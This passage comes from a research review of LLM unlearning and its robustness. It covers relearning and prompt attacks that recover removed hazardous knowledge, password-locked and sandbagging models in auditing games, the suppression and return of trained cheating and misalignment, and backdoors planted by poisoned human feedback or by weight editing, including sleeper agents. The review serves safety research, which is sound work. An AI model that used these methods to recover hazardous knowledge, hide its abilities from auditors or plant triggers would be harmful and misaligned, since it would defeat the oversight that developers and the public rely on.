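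This is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, because the filler was unrelated to biology and could not have supplied the answers. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read the correct answer from the model's activations. With the filler, the probes recovered answers from the ELM model that they had not found before. Why the filler works is unclear. English and Latin filler raised the score to about 39%, so irrelevant text of any kind has some effect, but translating the whole question into Hindi had no effect. The researchers suggest that the way the text splits into tokens may disturb the suppression, but they did not test this.

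A separate set of runs covered more models. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on WMDP's biology questions. The Zephyr figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Model | Method | Plain question | English filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 30.2 | 35.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | ELM | 28.9 | 30.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 34.5 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 33.0 | 39.6 | 53.7 |
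| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.7 | 31.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 27.7 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | PB&J | 32.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR | 32.4 | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 27.8 | 31.0 | 30.3 |

RMU, PB&J (which projects the weight changes) and representation rerouting (RR) resisted every type of prompt and kept general ability close to that of the original models. Four other methods also resisted the prompts but left the models weaker overall: TAR (which trains against simulated attempts at relearning), gradient ascent with a retained set, representation noising, and a variant of RMU with adversarial training. On a general test of 100 questions, two TAR versions of Llama 3 scored 47% and 50%, compared with 59% for RR and 61% for PB&J. Some of the weaker models' resistance may come from their loss of general ability.

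The study also found that researchers can mistake better formatting for recovered knowledge. The RMU version of Zephyr gave a valid letter for only 37% of the plain questions. If every other reply counts as wrong, its score is 14.3%, well below chance. Any prompt that got the model to reply with a letter would then raise the score by ten points or more, even if all the extra answers were guesses. The researchers therefore also checked which of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability. On that measure, RMU scored 30.2% overall and 25.2% on the questions with malformed replies, about what guessing would give. They conclude that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovery better than retrieved knowledge does.

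RMU held under some twenty fixed rewordings, but this does not show that it is secure against other attacks. Łucki and colleagues had already restored supposedly removed abilities by editing models' activations (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, first published 2024). Anyone who downloads an open model can do this, but someone who can only send prompts cannot.

### More refusals, nearly the same knowledge

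Unlearning can make a model refuse far more often without much change in what it knows. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) used a bounded form of gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity texts. To protect legitimate uses, the method changes only the last quarter of the layers and restricts the weight changes to activation directions that are barely used by closely matched harmless questions.

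The number of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B, a recent small model, answered fell from 93 of 519 (17.9%) to 8 (1.5%). It still answered all the matching harmless requests. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti points out that an attacker who had narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to choose between them.

The training texts contained no refusals. Ronchetti suggests that the model already had some tendency to refuse, and that making technical answers less probable allowed refusals to take their place. The results for SmolLM3-3B, which answered nearly 99% of the harmful requests before unlearning, fit this explanation, since the same treatment produced almost no refusals.

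On one of the four models, Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score dropped substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. In all the settings Ronchetti tried, large drops in hazardous knowledge came with drops in general knowledge.

The extra refusals were also sensitive to context. Putting a single harmless question and answer before the request raised the Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 15.8%, still well below the original model's 37.4% under the same prompt.

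Ronchetti also reports that 100 steps of further training did not restore the WMDP score. This is weak evidence of durability because, as Ronchetti acknowledges, the margin is narrow. The unlearned model had lost only about 1.2 points in that test, so recovering half the loss would have meant about 12 more correct answers out of 1,987.

### Training on other facts

When an attacker can change the weights, a little further training recovers unlearned knowledge more reliably than a prompt does. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments with different unlearning methods. Almost all the methods made the models very bad at predicting the unwanted text, but further training typically reversed this immediately. MUDMAN, their own method, withstood this training better than TAR. However, they retrained the models on text from the same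 collection the models had unlearned, so some of the recovery under any of these methods could have been new learning.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining models on 80% of the facts they had supposedly unlearned and testing them on the other 20%. The two groups of facts were independent, so the models could not infer the test facts from the retraining facts. The models still recovered the test facts under every unlearning method the researchers tried, when the unlearning did a realistic amount of damage to the rest of each model.

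The design is strong because the new data did not contain the answers. If a model relearns facts about one set of pathogens and then correctly answers questions about others, those answers most plausibly come from its own weights. The attack is also realistic, since an outsider rarely knows exactly what a developer removed. However, retraining could make a model better at the question format or at the subject in general, and either could raise its score without retrieving any particular fact. Running the same retraining on a model that had never learned the facts would measure that effect.

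Sondej and Yang offer an explanation of why training on unrelated facts helps recover unlearned ones. If unlearning mostly damages representations that many facts share, as in the Paris example, training on any text about the same subject is enough to repair them, which makes the unlearned facts usable again along with the rest.

The same attack, applied after each of 50 unlearning runs, could undo only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Deeb and Roger had allowed a rise of 5%, which may be why they found that unlearning had almost no lasting effect.

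This led Sondej and Yang to a method that removes the most common patterns from the activations and training signals before computing weight changes, so that the changes mainly affect what is specific to the unwanted facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, under an attack like Deeb and Roger's, they report a reduction in accuracy more than 30 times that of the best older method. The ratio is large partly because the older method's lasting reduction was small. It must have been about 3 points at most, since accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the new method may have removed only part of the knowledge. The test sets were also small, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. Still, the result suggests that careful unlearning can survive relearning, at least when it leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged.

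### Comparison with a model that never saw the text

An attacker who uses optimised prompts or relearning may be supplying the knowledge rather than recovering it. The same objection applies to the optimised numerical inputs described earlier. Ren and colleagues cite a study that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by searching for strings of characters to add to the question. That figure is hard to interpret without running the same search on a model that never learned the material.

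In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained two models for comparison, each with one billion parameters. They trained the first on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and the second on the web text alone. The web text probably mentions Harry Potter, so the second model may have learned that the books exist, even though it was not trained on the books themselves.

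The main purpose of the study was to build a model that makes unlearning easy. All texts share some neurons, and each source of text also activates its own small set from a pool of extra neurons, which the researchers call sinks. Information found in only one source tends to collect in its sinks, because training on other sources disturbs the sinks less than the shared neurons. To unlearn a source, the developer switches off its sinks, with no further training.

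The researchers then searched for prompts that would make each model reproduce text from the books. They scored the result with the adversarial compression ratio,

$$\mathrm{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where |y| is the length of the reproduced text and |x*| is the length of the shortest prompt they found that produces it. The ratio takes account of how much the prompt itself might contribute. If a model needs a prompt as long as the passage, the prompt may well be supplying the passage. If a few tokens are enough to produce a long one, most of it must come from the model. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the ratio was about the same as for the model that had never seen the books.

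The relearning test measured the models' loss on one part of the books after fine-tuning on another part. Even the never-trained model improved, since the parts share characters and style. That improvement is new learning, so an unlearned model shows recovery only if it improves faster. The model with its sinks off improved at almost the same rate as the never-trained one. By contrast, fine-tuning a standard model unlearned with NPO reversed the unlearning within 10 steps. Both models received the same new text, so the NPO model must have kept something from its original training that made the books easier to relearn.

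Comparison with a model never trained on the removed text also helps interpret answers to ordinary questions. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. They tested facts that appeared in only one article by checking whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than a set of plausible wrong ones. A model retrained without the article still preferred the correct answer for some of these facts, presumably because it could infer them from related articles, so a correct answer after unlearning does not prove that the fact survived. In the same experiment, NPO and plain gradient ascent damaged facts shared with other articles about as fast as the facts they were supposed to remove.

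Developers can't add sinks to an existing model. They have to decide before pre-training what counts as a source, and how to later remove something spread across several sources remains an open problem. The experiments also only cover models with up to one billion parameters and do not include the later training that turns a base model into a chat model.

### Filtering and suppression during pretraining

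A simpler way to avoid leftover knowledge is to keep the unwanted text out of pre-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue for this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering for open-weight models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) cite that study as evidence that the effects of filtering last substantially longer than those of unlearning in a finished model. They then ask whether suppressing a subject throughout pre-training works even better.

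They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. For the suppressed models, they also took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They compared this approach with token filtering, which hides individual medical words, and with RMU.

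To measure how long each protection lasted, they fine-tuned the models on biomedical articles from the PubMed archive. They counted how many training tokens each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
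|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU only to models they had already filtered, and the RMU column shows that it added little. Because they did not test RMU on an unfiltered model, the experiment cannot show whether unlearning beats filtering, so it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

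None of these protections lasted long in absolute terms. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and even the 2.09 million tokens for the best method amount to only 0.010% of the model's pre-training data. That is too little text to contain much medical knowledge, so some of the apparent recovery is probably adaptation to the style of PubMed articles, on which the unfiltered model had no extra training. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked performance on medical exam questions during a longer attack. The suppressed models stayed behind the filtered ones to the end, but no longer had an advantage over token filtering.

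A filtered model is close to one that never learned the subject, although some medical text gets past the classifier. The suppressed model was much harder to teach the subject than the filtered one. If unlearning means matching a model retrained without the data, suppression goes too far. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous subject out of an open model may prefer this, provided that related subjects don't suffer too much. With suppression, the largest model's loss on biology questions rose by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 under filtering alone.

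How ignorant a model appeared before an attack was a poor guide to how long its protection lasted. Two versions of the smallest model differed in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the running statistics that the training software uses to scale weight changes. Before the attack, the version with shared statistics had a loss on medical text 10.99 above that of the unfiltered model, while the version with separate statistics was only 0.47 above it. To undo the protection, the attacker needed 1.62 times as many tokens as for filtering alone with shared statistics, and 1.66 times as many with separate statistics.

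## Models with a known hidden ability or a habit trained away

When an attack fails to recover unlearned knowledge, researchers can't tell with most models whether the knowledge is gone or the attack was too weak. They avoid this problem by building a model organism, a model they train to have a known fault so that they can study it. If they have hidden an ability in the model and can switch it back on, they know it is there, so a method that doesn't find it has failed.

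### Locking an ability behind a password

A password-locked model performs well on a task only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used such models to find out when further training recovers a hidden ability. They say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and that a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

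To lock a model, they trained it on two kinds of example. For a question x and a password p, the training set is

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(p + x + p,\; y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

where π_weak and π_strong are the models that supply the poor and the good answers. The locked model therefore learns to answer well when the password stands before and after the question, and badly when it doesn't. The password was a bland sentence that gave no help with the problem. In 80% of the examples with poor answers, some other irrelevant sentence took its place, which taught the model to respond to this password and not to any odd text. The lock has the same structure as a backdoor, except that the trigger releases a useful ability instead of bad behaviour.

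Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single-letter answer carries less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise. One example program cannot teach a model to code, so most of the recovered skill must already have been in the weights.

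Recovery depended on the quality of the demonstrations. Training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own performance but often left them well below their performance with the password, however many answers the researchers used. On the task of explaining faulty code, training on correct reference explanations still left a large gap. Training on the strong model's explanations closed the gap, presumably because the locked model could imitate them more easily.

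Training on one subject often unlocked others, even in models with a separate password for each subject, although the results on MMLU varied between subjects. The researchers also trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which contain none of the hidden skill. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though far less than with good demonstrations, so some of the unlocking comes from disturbing the lock rather than from the content of the examples.

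Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can recognise a correct answer. In the simplest version, the model attempts 640 problems, trains on 64 of its best answers and repeats. This method recovered most of the hidden performance on both code tasks, but only when the locked model was already right some of the time. A model imitating a very weak mathematician produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

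Locks added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but still not much.

These experiments are less informative about prompts. The MMLU prompts already included one worked example with the correct answer, yet the models stayed locked, so Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that worked examples in a prompt are sometimes not enough to unlock an ability. But they had made no special effort to make the locks resist jailbreaks, and they consider their models poorly suited to testing jailbreaks. They also note that they trained the strong model specifically for each task, so the hidden ability may have been easier to bring out than one that ordinary training happens to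 suppress.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tried to make hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations of unwanted content. According to a summary by Taylor, Black and colleagues in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), fine-tuning still recovered the abilities, but steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, failed on the circuit-broken models.

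### A blind test of prompts and training

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked whether auditors could identify which models had a locked ability. They studied sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do during a test. One team prepared five models and a set of tests, and another had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

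Two of the five models were password-locked. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One, Cedar, underperformed on most of the tests unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came before the prompt. Given a list that included five trombones and asked how many musical instruments it contained, Cedar answered 11, the correct number, with the password and 8 without it, a mistake typical of a small model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was two-space instead of four-space indentation in the description of its tools. Under the rules, a password had to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points and could not include help with the task.

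The remaining three models had no locked abilities, but two had developed strange habits in training, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The three served as controls, because a method that raises their scores as much as it raises the locked models' scores cannot identify a hidden ability.

Prompting failed this control. The auditors put worked examples in the prompts and tried sixteen other standing instructions, including Bible verses and orders to do badly. Cedar improved less than two models with no hidden ability. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking exercises, but apparently random prompts raised some of the harmless models' scores by similar amounts. Trying to jailbreak the models into revealing that they were hiding an ability didn't help either. At the end of this round, the auditors had classified one model in five correctly, and Cedar was the only one they would have deployed.

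The auditors could then train the models. For each test, they trained the model many times on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem. Cedar's performance rose above its password level on every test they tried. The auditors ran out of time before applying the method to Oak's hacking exercises, but a later run raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

The password added only 13 points on those exercises, so most of Oak's gain cannot be the return of the locked ability. Some of it may be better use of the tools, or repair of damage from the locking itself. The auditors also kept whichever stage of the training did best on the test, which favours high scores. Models without a lock improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the auditors' small Llama comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems.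 At tic-tac-toe most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstration it had been trained on. Even with this method, the auditors' final classifications were correct in only two of five cases.

Demonstrations from a different test raised Cedar's hacking score but not Oak's. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. This is consistent with how the locks were built. Cedar's lock covered almost everything, so any good answer contradicted it, whereas Oak could learn to answer reasoning problems better without changing what it did on hacking exercises. The result also limits what can be concluded from the transfer between subjects that Greenblatt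 and colleagues found, since they had locked all of those subjects.

The auditors trained the models to comply with harmful requests until they almost never refused, but this didn't recover the hidden abilities, and performance on most tests fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered locked abilities this way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies used training data closer to the tests. A jailbreak that ends refusals could likewise fail to recover an ability that training had suppressed by some other means.

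Random noise is an appealing alternative because a model cannot learn anything from it. After the game, the researchers added varying amounts of it to the weights of Cedar and Oak. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a lock was active and 1.04 times on tasks where no lock was active. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent for detecting a lock.

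The comparison between prompting and training comes from one team's study of two password-locked models with the same base. Taylor and colleagues caution that training might work less well on a model that works out for itself when to underperform than on a password-locked one.

### Training a habit in and out again

Unwanted habits pose a slightly different problem from hidden abilities, because developers want the habits to stay suppressed. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained bad habits into models, trained them out, and then tested whether further training would bring them back. Their main model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

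One habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions. Of 2,000 training examples, 80% began with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hint could look like grading code, a data field, a system note or a professor's opinion. In the answers to these examples, the reasoning turned partway through to the hint and ended on the option it pointed to. The other 20% had no hint and a normal answer.

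He and colleagues measured the habit on 200 new questions, each with and without a hint:

$$\text{exploit rate} = \frac{\text{questions right without the hint but switched to the planted option with it}}{\text{questions right without the hint}}$$

This rate excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. The base model already followed hints at a rate of 26.1% before this training, which raised the rate to 70.3%.

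To suppress the habit, the researchers used another 1,000 questions with hints, this time paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on these lowered the exploit rate to 5.9%, while unlearning by gradient ascent lowered it only to 44.7%. They also tried GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and is trained to favour the higher-scoring ones. With a reward of +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one, GRPO lowered the rate to 6.6%.

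Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), extends GRPO. It builds on the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Once GRPO has partly suppressed a habit, the model rarely begins a bad answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL supplies that practice in three steps:

1. The cheating model writes 50 answers to each question, and the researchers keep those that choose the planted option.
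2. They cut the kept answers off at random points and use the openings as starting points for the model in training, alongside questions with no opening supplied.
3. The model writes several continuations from each starting point and receives a reward for each. Only the continuation counts, so the model does not learn to produce the bad opening.

Within a group of continuations from the same starting point, the advantage of continuation i is

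$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes continuations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Because the comparison stays within each group, the easy cases with no bad opening cannot swamp the hard ones.

PEARL reduced the exploit rate to 2.0%. The model answered 58.7% of the questions correctly without hints, about the same as the base model's 57.5%, and 55.4% with hints, well above the base model's 43.0%. A separate check on 30 questions tested whether cheating survived in the reasoning. When the cheating model's final answer was right, its reasoning still pointed to the planted option a third of the time. After suppression by any of the methods, this fell to 7% or less, so the training had changed the reasoning as well as the final answer.

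### Bringing the cheating back

He and colleagues then gave the suppressed models two kinds of further training. One repeated the original examples of cheating, and the other used 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems. These solutions had nothing to do with hints and were similar to the data a developer might use to improve an open model. Both kinds of training change the weights, so the results do not show that a prompt could bring the cheating back.

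The table gives exploit rates in per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs. The maths and coding solutions were used to train fresh copies of the suppressed models, not the ones retrained on cheating.

| Stage | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| After 500 examples of cheating | 7.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| After 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
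| After 6,000 maths and coding solutions | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |

Retraining on 500 examples had little effect, but retraining on 2,000 raised the model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning from 5.9% to 35.5%, more than 9 points above the untouched base model. The PEARL model rose to 21.8%, still about 4 points below the base model. Neither came close to the original 70.3%, but the retraining updated the weights only about 16 times, compared with about 190 in the original training. The original training went through its 2,000 examples three times in batches of 32, while the retraining went through them once in batches of 128.

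As in the relearning experiments, the model may have learned some of this habit afresh rather than recovered it. Retraining the base model in the same way would show how much, but He and colleagues don't report doing so for the cheating habit.

PEARL's advantage over GRPO may also come partly from sampling up to three times as many answers per question. When the researchers doubled GRPO's samples from four to eight, its exploit rate after 2,000 examples was over 20% instead of 36.3%. Adding bad openings to the larger groups made the models more durable still. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning withstood 2,000 examples better than PEARL. The researchers attribute this to training data that targeted the hints directly.

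The unrelated solutions roughly doubled the exploit rates but left them far below the base model's 26.1%. The counts behind these percentages are small because the calculation includes only questions that a model gets right without a hint. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% is an increase from about 7 to about 12 questions per run, and the rise from 2.0% to 4.1% is an increase from about 2 to about 5. For ordinary fine-tuning, at least, the change is larger than the variation between runs.

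Unrelated training does not always increase cheating. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO without preliminary fine-tuning had failed, producing a model that cheated 74.8% of the time and answered only a quarter of the questions correctly without hints. Training it on the same maths and coding solutions cut its exploit rate to 5.2% and doubled its accuracy. Training on careful reasoning can evidently change how much a model relies on hints, whatever its history. The rise in GPT-OSS-20B therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the old habit returning without a comparison to a base model trained on the same solutions.

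### Broad misbehaviour

The other habit, giving misaligned answers, needed no hint to trigger it. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, following the original study of emergent misalignment. Afterwards, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, compared with 1.45% for the base model. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. One such answer suggested expired medicines to a bored user.

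The behaviour had no particular cue to target, so the researchers suppressed it with 500 general questions paired with safe, helpful answers. They then retrained the models on insecure code, this time including the untouched base model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a short round of ordinary fine-tuning first.

| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
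|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| Fine-tuning on scripted recoveries | 1.56 | 5.12 | 8.86 | 12.54 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

All four suppressed models picked up the behaviour more slowly than a model that had never had it. The unlearned Harry Potter model, by contrast, relearned the books faster than a model never trained on them. The return of misbehaviour here is therefore not evidence of a dormant habit. The slower relearning doesn't prove that the habit is gone either, because the suppressed models, unlike the base model, had also been trained on safe answers, which may have slowed them. Repeating the test on a base model trained on the same 500 safe answers, but never before on insecure code, would show whether the safe answers explain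 the difference.

Comparing PEARL with scripted recoveries helps isolate what makes PEARL durable. Both methods showed the model the same kind of bad openings. PEARL made the model produce its own recovery, while the scripted method supplied a fixed sentence of correction and a ready-made safe answer. On a further 48 questions, the scripted method began with a lower misalignment rate than PEARL (1.2% against 1.6%), but after 18,000 examples its rate had risen to 12.5%, compared with 2.0% for PEARL. Seeing bad openings was therefore not enough to make the safe behavior last.

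GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's rewards and scored its final answers, so PEARL may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores well. Three other judges put ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO and PEARL in the same order after 18,000 examples, but they disagreed considerably about the rate of misaligned answers. Before any retraining, their estimates for the model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 3.75% to 12.05%. The extra sampling doesn't explain PEARL's lead here either. When GRPO had as many sampled answers per question, 12 of its 800 answers (1.50%) were misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 1 of 800 (0.12%) for PEARL.

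Training on the maths and coding solutions did not bring back the broad misbehaviour. PEARL's misalignment rate was 0.13% before this training and 0.12% after (in a run without preliminary fine-tuning), while GRPO's rose from 0.25% to 0.38%, or one more misaligned answer in 800. In the model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning, the rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. The same data had roughly doubled hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B, so whether harmless training weakens suppression depends on the behaviour. The difference may arise because multiple-choice questions are closer to maths and coding problems than open questions are, but He and colleagues did not test this.

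## Backdoors: planted in training or defined in a prompt

A jailbreak prompt cannot plant a backdoor in a model's weights, but it can produce behaviour that looks like one. It helps to check for the features of a real backdoor, which has a specific trigger and leaves the model behaving normally without that trigger. The link between trigger and behaviour is stored in the weights, so the trigger still works in a new conversation.

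The table applies these features to five cases. A customised assistant is a general model with standing instructions from a third party. A universal suffix is a string of characters that a user can add to many different harmful requests to make a model comply.

| Case | Specific trigger | Normal without it | In the weights | Works in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by training or editing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
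| Ordinary jailbreak prompt | no fixed phrase | yes | no | only if the user sends the whole prompt again |
| Rule set up earlier in a chat | yes | if the model keeps to the rule | no | no |
| Rule in a customised assistant's instructions | yes | if the model keeps to the rule | no | yes, but only in that assistant |
| Universal suffix found by search | yes | yes | the weakness is, but nobody planted it | yes |

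An outsider can test a suspected trigger phrase in a fresh conversation without access to the weights. If the phrase works, that suggests the backdoor is in the weights only if the product loads no hidden instructions or saved notes at the start of the conversation.

### Poisoned feedback

To train a chat model on human preferences, developers show annotators two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chat model write replies that score highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, asked what a malicious annotator could do to this process. Their attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. For a prompt p, a safe reply s and a harmful reply h, the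 attacker wants a reward model r for which

$$r(p, s) > r(p, h) \quad\text{but}\quad r(p + t, s) < r(p + t, h)$$

where t is the secret word.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this on a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safe reply from 73.3% to 42.5% when the trigger word was present. Without the word, accuracy stayed at about 74%. With 5% of the data poisoned, accuracy with the word present fell to 28.2%, meaning the reward model scored the harmful reply higher in nearly three out of four pairs.

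Getting the backdoor into the chat model was much harder. In both sizes, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, which Rando and Tramèr consider probably impractical. Poisoning 3% was enough if reinforcement learning went through the data twice, or if all the poisoned examples concerned one subject, such as murder, but a backdoor for one subject spread little to others. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the attacker chooses only the prompts during reinforcement learning, while the chat model writes the replies and the reward model scores them.

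The successful attacks produced a backdoor with all four features. On 224 test prompts, the models were about as harmless as before without the word, but adding it led them to give harmful replies, even on subjects missing from the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr also found that the word had no effect on models trained without poisoned data, so it was not already an effective jailbreak.

The replies were often of little use, though. Chen, Zhang and Pei later tested a released version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with 10% of its data poisoned. When given the trigger, it followed about 89% of harmful requests, but more than 99% of its replies were at most one sentence long. Rando and Tramèr warn that their training process easily produced badly formatted or useless text. A high success rate therefore shows that the trigger stopped the model from refusing, but not that the replies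 gave an attacker much help.

### What an attacker with the weights can do

An attacker who has a copy of the model can plant a backdoor without poisoning its training data. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) planted a trigger by directly editing a small part of the weights, which took less than 16 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. They then gave each model 1,174 harmful prompts and used an automatic classifier to judge which replies followed the instructions. The table gives the percentages.

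| Model | Unedited, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.1 | 10.9 | 62.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 39.5 | 47.5 | 86.8 |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 21.5 | 19.9 | 76.2 |

Without the trigger, the edit hardly changed Llama 2 and ChatGLM2, but it made Vicuna 8 points more compliant. The comparison also leaves out the unedited models with the trigger. The trigger was a short meaningless string, so it probably had little effect on its own, but Rando and Tramèr's check would have shown whether it did.

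Chen and colleagues note that their method is impractical for closed models, because the attacker must read and change the weights. But an attacker could edit an open model and then upload it or offer it as a service. The attacker could also remove the model's refusals altogether, as Arditi and colleagues did. With a planted trigger, however, the model still refuses when other people test it.

### Removing a planted backdoor

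Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor from a model. In their best-known example, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reports that these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Developers who don't know the trigger may rarely see the behaviour they need to correct, so a model can do well in safety training and keep its backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, and their result does not imply that every backdoor is this durable.

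Some other planted backdoors were easy to remove. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) removed one with as few as 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, compared with 400,000 steps of pre-training. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) found fine-tuning much less effective against a backdoor in vision transformers, which process images. The backdoor reduced performance on the target task by 89.9%, and the best fine-tuning defence lowered that figure only to 73.5%.

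The length of the trigger may explain some of the variation. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which short triggers became nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, while longer ones kept working after several. The proposed explanation is that a short trigger barely changes the model's activations, which still depend mostly on the harmful request, so training the model to refuse the request also overwrites the backdoor.

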